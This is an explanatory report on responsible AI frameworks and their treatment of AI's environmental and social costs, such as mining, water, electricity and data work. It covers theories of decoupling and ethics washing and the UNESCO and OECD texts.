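# Responsible AI frameworks and the environmental and social costs of AI

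## What responsible AI frameworks are and which costs are in dispute

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, defines responsible AI as the practices and governance mechanisms that aim to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems "safe, fair, and beneficial" and ensure they perform as intended. A responsible AI framework is a set of principles, standards or procedures that serves this aim. Governments, standards bodies and companies have issued hundreds of them, most of them voluntary. AI also depends on electricity, water, minerals and extensive human labour, and critics argue that the frameworks neglect these costs.

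Part of the disagreement comes from how responsible AI is defined. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues, 2025) lists six key principles: transparency, accountability, fairness, privacy, robustness and safety. All six concern how a finished system behaves or who answers for it. ICTworks' *10 Takeaways* (2024) gives a wider definition from the Global Index on Responsible AI, a comparison of countries. The Index's definition covers every stage of the "AI lifecycle and value chain" and makes everyone involved responsible for the human, social and environmental effects of their decisions. A chatbot that depends on badly paid workers and a dry region's drinking water could satisfy the six principles and still fail this definition. Stanford's list of dimensions falls between the two, since it now includes environmental sustainability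 but has no entry for labour.

### Types of framework and their force

Frameworks differ most in what happens to someone who ignores them. Lawyers separate hard law (statutes and regulations that a state can enforce) from soft law, which covers nearly everything else. Soft law is far more common. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report with funding from Google's charitable arm, cites counts of more than 600 soft-law programmes and more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards.

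Principles are the loosest form of responsible AI framework. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, published its AI Principles in 2019. They have 47 adherents, and an adherent that neglects them risks little more than embarrassment.

ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known management standard for AI, sets out the procedures an organisation should have, including who approves a system and how staff record its risks. An outside auditor can certify that the procedures exist and that staff follow them. Certification covers only these procedures, so two certified firms may use very different amounts of water. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US government's standards agency, NIST, offers comparable guidance for voluntary use.

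An impact assessment is a study, usually done before launch, of the harm a system might do. It has more force when a regulator asks for it, because the regulator can block a system that lacks one. A company that assesses itself can ignore the result and launch the system anyway. A company's own AI policy binds its staff only as long as management wants it to, although a false public statement about the policy may break consumer law.

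Laws add penalties and can also require an outside check. Faveri and colleagues give the example of New York City's Local Law 144, which bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year.

Soft law can acquire legal force, which matters for the defence of voluntary frameworks. A legislature can write a standard into a statute by reference. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes the EU's more elaborate method, in which the law sets the result, European standards bodies specify ways to demonstrate it, and an assessment verifies the demonstration. Regulators presume that a company that meets the standards complies with the law.

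Soft law also provides terms that later statutes use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act uses the OECD's definition of an AI system.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules for general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task) in places that host no leading developer. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it found are in binding law. The study covered safety provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reports. The figure is therefore evidence of how binding AI rules are in general, but it does not measure how well those places protect water or workers.

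### From the mine to the user

The servers that run a retailer's customer service chatbot contain gallium, indium, silicon and tellurium, among other materials, which must be mined where recycled supplies are lacking. The National Engineering Policy Centre's *Engineering Responsible AI* (2025), a report by British engineering bodies, lists the damage from mining as lost land and habitat, chemical pollution and pressure on fresh water.

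An average chip plant needs more than 37 million litres of ultrapure water a day, according to the Centre's figures. Chip plants also produce toxic by-products. The inputs for a chip cross around 70 international borders, and no single government oversees the whole supply chain.

Data workers label, rate, write or moderate what AI systems learn from or produce. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026), a review of 1,291 studies, reports that this work is often insecure and badly paid, and that women and workers in poorer countries do a disproportionate share of it. Developers also train models on writing and images whose makers may receive nothing.

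The developer then trains the model in a data centre, which draws electricity for its machines and often water to cool them. The same computation causes more emissions on a coal-heavy grid than on a clean one, and a litre of water matters more in a drought. Companies can count the emissions in two ways. Location-based accounting uses the emissions of the grid that supplies the building. Market-based accounting gives the company credit for clean-power contracts it has bought. Whichever method the company uses, nearby residents may have to compete with the data centre for power and water.

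Every answer to a customer takes computation, and over a popular model's life this can cause more emissions than training did. The retailer may also buy software that assigns, monitors, pays or disciplines its own staff. This practice, called algorithmic management, can reduce workers' autonomy and add to their stress. The servers become electronic waste when they wear out or newer chips make them uneconomic.

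| Cost | Who bears it | Who could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals | Miners, people near mines, ecosystems | Mining firms and the states that license them; hardware makers, through what they buy |
| Chip making | Plant workers; communities that share the water supply | Chip makers; the large customers who set specifications |
| Data work | The workers | AI developers, through contract terms; outsourcing firms; labour regulators |
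| Electricity | Other users of the grid; everyone, through emissions | Developers, through model size; data-centre operators; power suppliers; users |
| Water | Homes and businesses on the same supply | Operators, through siting and cooling; water and planning authorities |
| Effects on neighbours | Residents | Planning authorities; operators |
| Algorithmic management | Monitored workers | Employers; software suppliers; labour regulators |
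| Electronic waste | Waste workers and people near dumps | Operators, through longer use and repair; manufacturers |

The retailer appears only twice in the right-hand column, as a user and as an employer. It can practise what some engineers call frugal AI, which means first asking whether a task needs AI and then using the least resources that will do it. But it has almost no influence over how a mine operates. Most costs in the table are upstream harms, which arise when the system is made, and a chain of contracts separates the people who suffer them from the firm whose name is on the product.

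One kind of framework tries to follow those contracts. The OECD's 2026 guidance for AI companies defines due diligence as the process by which a business identifies, prevents, mitigates and accounts for the harm it may do. This includes harm directly linked to the business through its suppliers and other partners. The guidance uses "risk" to mean risk to people and the environment, while many other corporate documents use it to mean risk to the company and may give little weight to a mine collapse three suppliers away.

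### Direct costs, indirect costs and jobs

All of these costs are direct, meaning that AI uses up a resource or that someone works for it or under it. Indirect costs come from what people do with the technology. *Bridging the Gap* (Luccioni, Pistilli and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of advertising that increases consumption and AI in the oil and gas industry. It cites a press estimate that one Microsoft contract to expand oil production could enable emissions of up to 640 per cent of the company's carbon removal targets. How much of those emissions to attribute to the contract is arguable, since some of the oil might have been extracted anyway. Another indirect cost is the rebound effect, in which growth in use cancels some or all of the savings from greater efficiency.

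Indirect costs could be larger than direct ones, but researchers know much less about them. Only 11 per cent of the environmental studies in Luna Carmeno and colleagues' review covered such system-wide effects, and the reviewers found no study that explicitly assessed whether AI strengthens high-emission industries. Striking individual cases support the argument about oil, but so far there is no estimate of the total effect.

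Upstream social harm has received even less attention. About one per cent of the 768 studies of human well-being examined it, or roughly a dozen at most. The main database searches stopped at the end of 2024, so newer work may have narrowed the gap.

Job loss is also a social cost, and for many people the most worrying one. The review found evidence of both displaced workers and higher productivity, with the balance uncertain. Job loss results from what AI systems can do, and the remedies lie mostly in employment, training and tax policy, whereas the dispute over responsible AI frameworks is mainly about the labour and resources that AI consumes. That labour includes the work of people who keep their jobs but are managed by software.

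### The charge and the reply

Critics argue that responsible AI frameworks examine the finished product and ignore how it was made. In their view, a system can then be called "responsible" even if its worst harms are never examined, and the label makes stricter rules look unnecessary. *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* (Thomas, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) supports the first claim. Assurance means producing evidence, such as audits and certificates, that a system is legal, ethical and sound. The paper finds that assurance concentrates on harms to individuals and on harms that appear once a system is in use, and generally overlooks the collective harms of development.

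Defenders reply that other products, such as laptops, also depend on mining. They argue that environmental, planning and labour laws already govern mines, power stations and workplaces, so a framework for AI should deal with what is new about AI. They add that voluntary rules are adopted quickly and often prepare the way for binding ones. Faveri and colleagues say the OECD's principles played a significant part in shaping regulation and policy in the EU, Japan, Canada and Latin America.

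Much of this dispute depends on whether other laws actually cover the costs, and they may do so unevenly. London Business School has published an argument that two decades of work have produced a sophisticated system for governing environmental harm, while AI's social footprint has no equivalent. If that is right, the defenders' reply that other laws cover these costs is stronger for carbon than for data work. It is weaker still where the harm occurs in a country that cannot or does not enforce its own laws.

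Not all critics want to discard the frameworks. OECD Watch, a civil-society network, had lobbied for a stronger text of the OECD's guidance. Its *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* criticizes the guidance for failing to list AI's harms to workers and the environment, but still recommends that campaigners use it. The guidance applies to suppliers of hardware and data as well as to AI developers.

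### Four questions for any framework

Four questions make it possible to compare a one-page policy with a statute:

1. Does the framework name the cost?
2. Does it give someone a duty to act on it?
3. Do outsiders check the duty?
4. Does the framework reduce the cost?

A responsible AI framework might include a familiar type of clause, such as this invented example: "We will minimise the environmental impact of our models." The clause names a cost only vaguely, because "environmental impact" might mean electricity alone or might include water and mining. It also creates no usable duty, because it doesn't say who is responsible, set a deadline, or give a starting figure, so outsiders have nothing to check. The company could halve the electricity used per answer, sell three times as many answers, and sincerely claim to have kept its word even though its total electricity use had risen by 50%.

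A better clause might require the head of data centres to cut the water drawn at each site by a tenth within two years, and to publish meter readings that an independent auditor has verified. That would answer the first three questions. Answering the fourth requires evidence from outside the text and care in identifying causes, because water use may fall after a wet summer or because the company moved the work elsewhere. Local Law 144 has the same structure, though it addresses bias, which is not among the harms in the table. It places a duty on employers and requires an independent audit, but one would still have to study hiring to learn whether bias fell.

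### Washing and decoupling

Ethics washing means using ethical language or procedures to win trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct. Greenwashing means using false, vague or selective claims to make environmental performance look better than it is. The invented clause would be greenwashing if a company relied on its vague wording to impress customers.

Decoupling is a broader term from the study of organisations, and it does not imply wrongdoing. It means a gap between an organisation's formal policy and its practice, or between its practice and the policy's intended result. In the second case, a company can follow its policy fully without reducing the harm, because the policy addressed the wrong thing. Gadekallu and colleagues describe ethical standards for AI and their implementation as "decoupled".

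An impression of control can therefore arise without any intent to deceive. Frameworks exist partly to create confidence, as their sponsors openly say. *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* presents the guidance as a way for businesses to demonstrate that markets and societies can trust their AI. Suppose the chatbot's developer accurately reports that each answer now takes less electricity, and its ethics board approves the model after an honest review for bias. The retailer's purchasing manager reads both documents and wrongly assumes that somebody is monitoring total electricity use and the pay of the data workers. Statistics can also mislead unintentionally. Stanford HAI reports that the share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24 to 11 per cent, but this figure does not measure whether any environmental or social cost fell. An investigator can find decoupling without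 proving bad faith, but needs the meter readings and payslips as well as the policy.

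## Theoretical arguments about why frameworks might give only an appearance of control

A purchasing manager could read two honest documents and understandably, but wrongly, conclude that somebody is watching total electricity use. Some critics of responsible AI frameworks blame such mistakes on the documents' narrow scope, while others blame how the drafters picture AI, the habits of large organisations, the interests of AI companies, or a general faith in technology. These explanations matter because each calls for a different remedy. For example, a longer checklist would close a gap in scope, but it would do little about a company that treats checklists as publicity.

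A framework gives only an appearance of control if the environmental or social harm continues much as before and the framework leads someone to believe otherwise. Most of the theoretical writing argues that the harm continues but assumes that someone is misled.

### Scope: checking the product and missing its supply chain

Thomas and colleagues offer the simplest argument, which needs no assumption about anyone's motives:

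1. AI assurance mostly examines harm to individuals from systems already in use.
2. Much of the harm from AI occurs earlier, in mining, processing, data work and training, and falls on groups or whole societies.
3. A system can therefore pass the usual checks and earn the label "ethical" while its production does serious damage.

They conclude that assurance should cover the whole supply chain.

The second step relies on a grid whose columns are stages in the life of an AI system (extracting resources, processing them, and deploying the system). Its rows separate harm to individuals, to smaller groups such as an indigenous community, and to societies. For example, unfair surveillance of one person goes in the deployment column. Training emissions, chemical waste and water use go in the processing column, in the row for societies.

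For the first step, Thomas and colleagues reviewed how far methods that other industries use on their supply chains had been applied to AI. Environmental assessments of AI had concentrated on energy and carbon, with less attention to water, biodiversity and rare-earth mining. Social impact assessment, which has helped to bring companies and rural communities together over mining projects, had hardly been applied to AI's suppliers. The review dates from early 2024, and the OECD's later guidance covers stages further up the supply chain.

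Defenders of these frameworks prefer to leave the supply chain to environmental and labour law. They argue that the cobalt in a server could as easily have gone into another product, and that specialists in statistical bias are poorly qualified to inspect cobalt mines.

Thomas and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that shared supply chains are a reason to connect AI assurance to the older checks, and propose making it part of a company's wider supply-chain governance. They also argue that AI has made some old problems worse, because one general-purpose model may serve many companies in many sectors, making it harder to tell who is responsible for what.

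Dividing oversight among frameworks is sensible in principle, but it works only if they leave no gaps. Investors' ratings of environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance assess whole companies, while AI audits assess single systems, so both can miss the emissions from training a particular model. Thomas and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft's sustainability reports which found that the company acknowledged issues related to AI but discussed few specific harms. They also note that Intel took more than four years to understand its own supply chain, which had over 19,000 suppliers in 100 countries. Intel's experience shows that a determined company can trace its suppliers, but also that a labour inspector in one country has little hope of doing so.

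Widening a framework's scope also creates difficulties. A company could earn a high score for its treatment of workers while it pollutes a river. It could also train its models on renewable power but store that power in batteries that increase demand for cobalt from dangerous mines.

None of this makes a narrow framework deceptive. A hotel's fire safety certificate doesn't cover the wages of the people who made its bricks, and guests don't assume it does. "Responsible" and "ethical" are broader words than "fire-safe", so the risk of misunderstanding is greater. Researchers could find out whether buyers do misunderstand by asking purchasing managers what they think a certificate covers.

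The omission of mining from a framework is weak evidence that the framework's scope gives only an appearance of control, because people who think environmental and labour laws should cover mining would also expect the framework to omit it. The evidence would be stronger if harm continued at a supplier where no regulator or auditor had an effective duty to act, and buyers believed that somebody had checked. The argument is weaker if environmental and labour laws reduce the harm at the mine, the chip plant and the labelling office without an AI framework.

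### Framing: separate tools and future harms

In *Responsible AI*, a legal study based on documents and fieldwork, Jennifer Raso (2024) argues that a longer list of harms might still fail to address the problem if its drafters misunderstand AI. Her main example is the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence. Researchers, mostly from the University of Montréal, led two years of consultations on the Declaration and released its ten principles in December 2018.

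Raso's argument starts from the preamble, which contrasts autonomous systems with "natural intelligence" and says that only the latter could once process large quantities of information or recognise objects. Raso objects that people always needed colleagues, records, tools and institutions to do such things, and that today's machines need people to design them and to collect and label their data. A drafter who treats the machine as separate from these contributors tends to write duties for the machine and its designer and to overlook everyone else involved, a tendency Raso calls "individualizing".

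The other distinction is between the future and the past and present. The title refers to the development of AI, as if the systems did not yet exist, and the principles treat harm as a possibility. But by 2018 algorithmic systems had already wronged people, for instance by refusing them benefits. Placing harm in the future, which Raso calls "futurizing", also allows responsibility for it to be postponed. Raso concludes that the two distinctions leave responsible AI initiatives with a poor understanding of what they are trying to govern.

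Raso writes about digital government, such as border control and social benefits, so anyone who applies the argument to environmental and labour costs has to show that it carries over. It carries over easily to data work, because drafters who picture a machine on its own overlook the people who label its data, among others. It carries over less easily to electricity, because a person can think of a refrigerator as a separate object and still read its energy label. But picturing machines separately tends to hide how many there are and how fast that number is growing.

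Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, make a related complaint about how companies and the press report energy use. A figure for one query or one video makes consumption look like the user's choice, and has led to calls for people to stop thanking chatbots. Yet companies design chatbots to suggest follow-up questions, which encourages more use. Maitra and colleagues do not excuse careless users, but they argue that attention in public debate is limited and that talk of personal virtue crowds out talk of regulation. Engineers still need the figure for one query, because total use is that figure multiplied by the number of queries. But if a company publishes the figure for one query and withholds the number of queries, the public cannot calculate the total.

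The Declaration also contains evidence against the framing argument. One of its ten principles is sustainable development, so the picture of AI that Raso criticises did not stop its drafters from naming an environmental aim. Raso accepts that a visionary document will look ahead, and any rule about what people must do refers to future conduct. The Declaration is also only one text, and it predates the boom in generative AI.

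According to Raso, the public record does not show who took part in the consultations on the framework or how much room they had to dissent, and the drafting team had no experts from disability studies, race studies or the social study of technology. Raso wants drafters to invite people who disagree with them, and to attach duties to particular points in the system, such as building a database or training front-line staff.

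That proposal suggests a test. If framing shapes content, frameworks that critics and affected workers helped to write should impose more duties to address present and upstream harm than frameworks written by developers and their academic partners. If the two groups of frameworks turned out to be similar, or if a framework with a crude picture of AI still set firm limits on water use, framing would matter less than Raso thinks.

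### Organisations: policies that drift away from the work

An organisation still has to carry out even a well-framed document, and sociologists have long doubted that formal policies govern what organisations do. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave the classic explanation. Organisations gain legitimacy and resources by adopting departments, programmes and procedures that society regards as proper, whether or not these improve their work. Meyer and Rowan's examples include programmes for safety and environmental pollution. These general rules often conflict with the practical demands of a particular job, and close inspection would expose the conflict. The organisation therefore lets its work diverge from its policy, keeps its goals vague (hospitals "treat, not cure, patients") and avoids collecting data on results.

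Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards and government bodies help maintain the appearance of control because they often find it more convenient to accept credentials at face value than to inspect what is behind them. For AI, the equivalent credentials would be a page of principles, an ethics committee and a template for impact assessments. A company might adopt all three because its competitors have them, and its customers might be satisfied to learn that they exist.

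Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling does not require anyone to lie. They describe the confidence that holds a decoupled organisation together as "in no way fraudulent", and suggest that it may be the most reasonable way to get people to do their best. They also take no position on whether decoupling is good or bad for society. Their theory is therefore a poor basis for accusing companies of deceit, though it is a much better reason not to count the adoption of a policy as evidence of its effect.

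Meyer and Rowan's theory also has limits that critics of AI frameworks sometimes neglect. It places organisations on a scale from producers whose output is easy to judge and whose success depends on efficiency to bodies such as schools, whose results are hard to appraise. An AI company has activities at both ends. It pays for every unit of electricity and has good reason to measure it closely, whereas the fairness of a model or the welfare of a subcontractor's staff is harder to judge and costs the company less to ignore. The theory should therefore predict looser links between policy and practice for data work than for energy, although a company that measures its energy use may not publish the results.

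A policy can also fail when everybody follows it, because the activity it requires may not achieve its goal. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) consider this gap between means and ends more common and more consequential today than the older gap between policy and practice. Growing demands for accountability push organisations to do what their policies require, even where nobody knows whether it works. Bromley and Powell expect the gap to make internal structures more complicated, keep organisations in permanent reform and divert resources from their main goals. For instance, a developer could make every team complete an environmental form before each training run, hire staff to check the forms and revise them every year, without changing how much electricity it uses.

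Stricter enforcement may not help. Wijen (2014), in *Means vs. ends in opaque institutional fields*, argues that where observers struggle to see what people do and what effect it has, rigid rules improve compliance but leave adopters too little freedom to pursue the underlying goal. Closing the gap between rules and practice may therefore widen the gap between practice and the goal. For example, data-centre operators can often save water by using cooling equipment that takes more electricity, so a uniform limit on water could make sense in a desert but waste electricity beside a large river. Wijen thinks institutions can reduce this trade-off if they are designed to lead adopters to take the goal as their own. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) challenged the idea in a commentary, *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*

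In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power doubts that auditing is a cure for these problems. He describes an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, which spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. In the book's subtitle, he calls the results "rituals of verification". Power suspects that auditors come to check an organisation's systems of control more than the activity those systems are supposed to control. ISO/IEC 42001 certification fits this description closely, because it covers a company's procedures but not its use of water or electricity.

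Power's thesis uses the word "audit" for many different practices, so it is a weaker guide to any one of them. Reading a water meter, for example, is a very different job from reading a policy manual. Rituals may also have effects. Power has since published a self-critical account of the thesis, and in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024) he answers critics with a model in which the audit trail is itself a "formative process". If keeping records shapes the organisation that keeps them, staff who must record their water use may start to think about it.

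*Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) provides some evidence from outside AI on how often decoupling is deliberate. The study covered 17 multinational corporations and drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside the firms. Companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where managers responded locally, without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged without intent. This is a reason to expect AI companies to differ too, and to doubt any explanation that treats them all as cynical or all as confused.

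The older kind of decoupling occurs when staff launch systems without the assessments their policy requires, or do not know that the policy exists. Surveys and interviews can detect both. The gap between means and ends shows up when compliance is high but the environmental or social costs do not fall. Evidence that companies with a framework reduce these costs more than similar companies without one, or more than they did before adopting it, would count against both arguments. A company that voluntarily let outsiders inspect its meters and its suppliers' payrolls would also be hard to reconcile with Meyer and Rowan's expectation that such organisations minimise inspection.

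### Interests: ethics washing and the need to grow

Sociologists of organisations can explain an empty policy without a villain. The argument from interests is less forgiving:

1. AI companies must grow to satisfy investors and keep ahead of competitors.
2. At present they grow by building larger models and more data centres, and by keeping the cost of data and labour low.
3. These companies write many responsible AI frameworks and influence others.
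4. Companies do not adopt rules that threaten their growth.

If these arguments are right, the frameworks will leave the main sources of harm alone, and their real use is to win trust and hold off legislation. Wagner (2018) makes this accusation in the title of *Ethics as an escape from regulation*. Its subtitle refers to both ethics washing and "ethics-shopping", and with hundreds of codes available, a company could choose one that requires little of it.

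Much of the recent evidence for this argument concerns corporate influence over research. In *Irresponsible AI*, Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues (2025) cite a study of two leading machine-learning conferences, where the share of papers with an author from a big technology company rose from 13 per cent in 2008/09 to 47 per cent in 2018/19. They add that seven of the twelve board members of NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, had corporate affiliations in 2025. They think this influence has directed the field towards ever larger, general-purpose systems, which suit the companies with the most data and computing power. They also say that technology companies have abandoned climate pledges that were already weak.

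These figures show who does the research, but they don't establish who decides what goes into a framework. Governments and international bodies wrote many of the best-known frameworks, though companies lobby these institutions. A dropped pledge fits the argument better, but how well it fits depends on whether the company gave it up to protect growth or because it had misjudged what was possible.

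The fourth premise is too strong. A company saves money when it uses less electricity for each answer, so it will readily adopt a rule that requires this. Companies may also accept costly rules if their rivals must obey them too, or if a scandal would cost more. It is more defensible to say that companies will accept rules on efficiency and resist limits on totals. This claim can also be tested against the texts of voluntary frameworks, which should contain many promises about energy per unit of computing and very few ceilings on energy, water or the number of data centres.

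Insiders who try to go further may come into conflict with the same interests. Raso recalls the case of Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, whom Google dismissed in December 2020 after she refused to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google described her departure as a resignation. The paper's criticisms included the resources that such models consume, which are among the costs this report covers. One case cannot show how companies usually behave, but it shows that a company can employ people to study responsibility and still object to what they write.

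Defenders of frameworks can answer that a written commitment may be useful to people the company did not mean to help. An engineer who objects to a project can point to the company's own principles, and a campaigner can quote them to journalists, investors or a court. Although they distrust the industry, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues recommend petitions, walkouts, whistleblowing and above all unions as ways to change companies from within. People who take these actions can appeal to a published standard, but the standard does not protect them, and unions have won concessions without an ethics code.

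Dismissing ethics altogether can also do harm. Some philosophers use the term "ethics bashing" for treating moral reasoning as if it were the same thing as a corporate ethics board. Somebody who rejects both cannot explain why underpaying data workers is wrong, or why a binding law would be better than a voluntary code. Companies' misuse of ethical language is a reason to watch how they use it.

The larger reply to the ethics-washing charge is that soft law can prepare the way for binding rules. The Montréal Declaration openly had this aim. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and a driving force behind it, wrote that its principles would form a basis for new rules and laws, because existing laws did not always suit the new situation. Raso, a critic, adds that professional codes for lawyers and engineers are just as broad as AI principles, but licensing bodies, complaints procedures and penalties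 support them. Vague principles can therefore work when somebody has the power to interpret and enforce them.

The timing is consistent with the claim that soft law leads to binding law. Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policy for Whom?*, describe a decade of rapid growth in principles, guidelines and standards, along with a "regulatory turn" that has produced binding laws in the EU, South Korea and elsewhere. But this is weak evidence that the principles led to the laws, since public alarm about AI could have produced both. Ericson and colleagues, who write from an openly anti-capitalist position, also criticize the laws. They argue that the EU's AI Act defines risk mainly by its effect on particular users, that the law treats group harm as an exception, and that legislators seldom forbid a use of AI outright. If a principle leaves out upstream harm, a statute that merely codifies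 it will too. Defenders of soft law therefore need to show that the neglected costs are added at some stage on the way to legislation.

Ethics washing, strictly defined, is deliberate, so the best evidence for it would be documents that show intent. They might show that a company cited its voluntary code to legislators as a reason not to regulate, while its managers privately admitted that the code changed nothing. A pattern of companies dropping commitments whenever they became expensive would be weaker evidence. The argument would be less convincing if companies gave up profitable projects to keep a voluntary promise, or if legislators took the text of a voluntary framework and added duties that the companies had opposed.

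### Ideology: improving AI without asking whether to use it

In *The Problem of Sustainable AI*, Paul Schütze (2024) criticises the belief that AI can help to solve the climate crisis if people develop it responsibly. This objection would apply even to a well-meaning company that measured all its water use and paid its data labellers properly. Following the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe, Schütze distinguishes "AI for sustainability" from the "sustainability of AI". The first means using AI to reduce damage elsewhere, for example by managing an electricity network, and the second means reducing the damage that AI itself does.

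The argument has three steps:

1. AI in its present form depends on economic, environmental and social exploitation, from the mines to the collection of personal data.
2. People who promote sustainable AI take the use of AI for granted and ask only how to do it better.
3. Their vision suits the companies that sell AI, and it draws attention away from political or social solutions that might need no AI.

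Schütze concludes that sustainable AI creates an "illusion of moving forward" while leaving the sources of harm in place. On this account, even critics can reinforce the illusion, because everyone can agree that AI should be greener and fairer, and people stop discussing whether to build it.

Schütze's argument relies heavily on an analogy with the Chicago River, taken from the journalist Elizabeth Kolbert. Engineers reversed the river to meet the needs of industry, which opened a path towards the Great Lakes for Asian carp, an invasive fish that had escaped from ponds. The authorities then electrified part of the river to stop the carp. Schütze sees the same pattern in the use of AI to manage forests and water supplies that industry has damaged. But Schütze reports that the electric barrier had so far kept the carp out of Lake Michigan. It would have been better not to need the barrier,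 but people living with the results of an earlier mistake may reasonably want one that works.

Schütze likewise grants that AI may provide good solutions in water management, energy and transport, but holds that their costs are considerable. This is a claim about how costs compare with benefits, which the essay does not calculate. A tool that causes emissions can still prevent more than it causes. Much of the essay covers the history of data collection under capitalism, but a technology's origin is a poor guide to the net effect of a particular use.

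The argument is also hard to test in its broadest form, because a company's failure to cut its emissions would confirm it, while Schütze could explain a success as the system only repairing itself. Another limitation is that the argument criticizes a vision of AI's role in climate policy, so it applies to responsible AI frameworks only where they reflect that vision.

The claim about the missing question is much easier to examine and the most relevant to frameworks. Schütze quotes two other scholars' complaint that people try to repair a flawed AI system without considering "a different system or no system at all". Frugal AI is a partial answer, since it begins by asking whether a task needs AI. Proposals for an economy that does not depend on growth would go further. One can test the claim by checking whether a framework has a stage at which a project can be rejected, who can reject it,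 and whether they ever do. If hundreds of assessments all end in approval, with only minor changes such as adjustments to cooling equipment, Schütze's suspicion will look justified. If organisations regularly drop projects because a simpler method would do, or because the water supply cannot support another data centre, the framework has some real control.

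## What voluntary frameworks say about energy, ecology and labour

In 2019, the wording of responsible AI frameworks clearly showed that they ignored the environmental and social costs of AI. Today most of the best-known frameworks mention the environment, some of them in detail, although few mention water and hardly any discuss the people who label data. The larger gap is that frameworks that name these costs seldom require a particular person to reduce them, and seldom let outsiders check.

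### The early counts

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, coded the principles in 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73 of them and sustainability in only 14. Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 guidelines and found that hardly any dealt with the labelling work, energy and raw materials behind AI systems.

These counts support the charge of omission for the period they cover. They may even understate the omission, because Jobin and colleagues' sustainability category included the use of AI to protect nature, so fewer than 14 documents may have discussed AI's own footprint. But both counts predate the boom in generative AI and the main international texts now in force. They also give a consultancy's web page the same weight as a text that 193 governments adopted, so the wording of the most influential frameworks is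 a better guide to what frameworks say now.

### UNESCO's Recommendation

In November 2021, those governments adopted UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It lists environmental protection among its aims and employment among its ethical concerns, and has a policy chapter on each. In its summary of the environmental chapter, UNESCO calls on states to account for the direct and indirect impact of AI systems and their data infrastructure, and to mitigate the harm. The chapter names energy consumption, carbon emissions and the extraction of raw materials, and addresses businesses as well as governments.

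The chapter also directs states to favour methods that need less data and energy, and it rules out AI where the environmental harm would be disproportionate. The Recommendation's opening paragraph describes ethics as a basis "to accept or reject AI technologies". So Schütze's complaint that people discuss how to improve AI without asking whether to use it doesn't apply to this text, however governments have implemented it.

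The Recommendation covers labour in less depth. Its chapter on the economy and labour deals mainly with skills, job markets and a fair transition for workers whose jobs are at risk. But someone who labels images for a subcontractor has a job because of AI, and needs better pay more than retraining. The Recommendation's definition of the AI life cycle runs from research and design to "disassembly and termination", which includes electronic waste, but it omits mining, which appears only in the environmental chapter.

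Member states apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis" and evaluate their own policies. It is at least clear that governments are responsible for applying it, but they have no deadline or numerical target. The participation of the United States, which has the most leading developers, is also doubtful. It was outside UNESCO in 2021, rejoined in 2023 and has announced that it will leave at the end of December 2026.

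### The OECD's principles and guidance

In 2024, the OECD added environmental sustainability to the goals of responsible AI in its AI Principles. The Principles also refer to internationally recognised labour rights, which would include a data worker's right to join a union. Neither reference gives a company anything to measure. Another change in 2024 may matter more. Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* that the Principles now refer directly to the OECD's standards for responsible business conduct, which apply to supply chains in any industry.

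The OECD's due diligence guidance applies those standards to AI. According to NOVA BHRE's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, it appeared on 19 February 2026. The OECD sets out six steps, and a chatbot developer could apply them to its data workers as follows:

1. Embed responsible conduct in company policy, for example by adding fair pay to the purchasing rules.
2. Identify harm, by finding out which contractors label the data and what they pay.
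3. Stop, prevent or mitigate the harm, perhaps by paying contractors more on condition that wages rise.
4. Track whether wages do rise.
5. Publish what the company has done.
6. Help to put things right, for instance by making up lost pay.

A developer that did all this would meet most of the critics' demands. But the steps do not direct it to start with data workers, and it could spend all its effort on bias or privacy.

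That is why descriptions of the guidance differ so much. G&Institute's *An Update on Global Regulations and New Enterprise Guidance by OECD* says it covers risks from critical mineral extraction to effects on end users. TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee at the OECD, objects in *Risk-agnostic approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* that it does not single out particular risks. The unions had expected concrete actions to protect workers, with clear examples. Manushya Foundation, a human rights organisation, argues that the guidance helps keep cobalt miners and other supply-chain workers invisible. Both kinds of description can be accurate, because the guidance's procedure may cover mining without specifically mentioning miners.

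Allison-Hope and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, make a reasonable case for a general procedure. They argue that broad processes last longer than rules for particular technologies, and that human rights treaties, which include the rights to health and to just conditions of work, already provide a full list of harms. They also recommend ranking risks by how many people suffer, how badly, and whether anyone can repair the damage. A company that applied these criteria honestly would probably rank a fatal mine collapse above a biased film recommendation.

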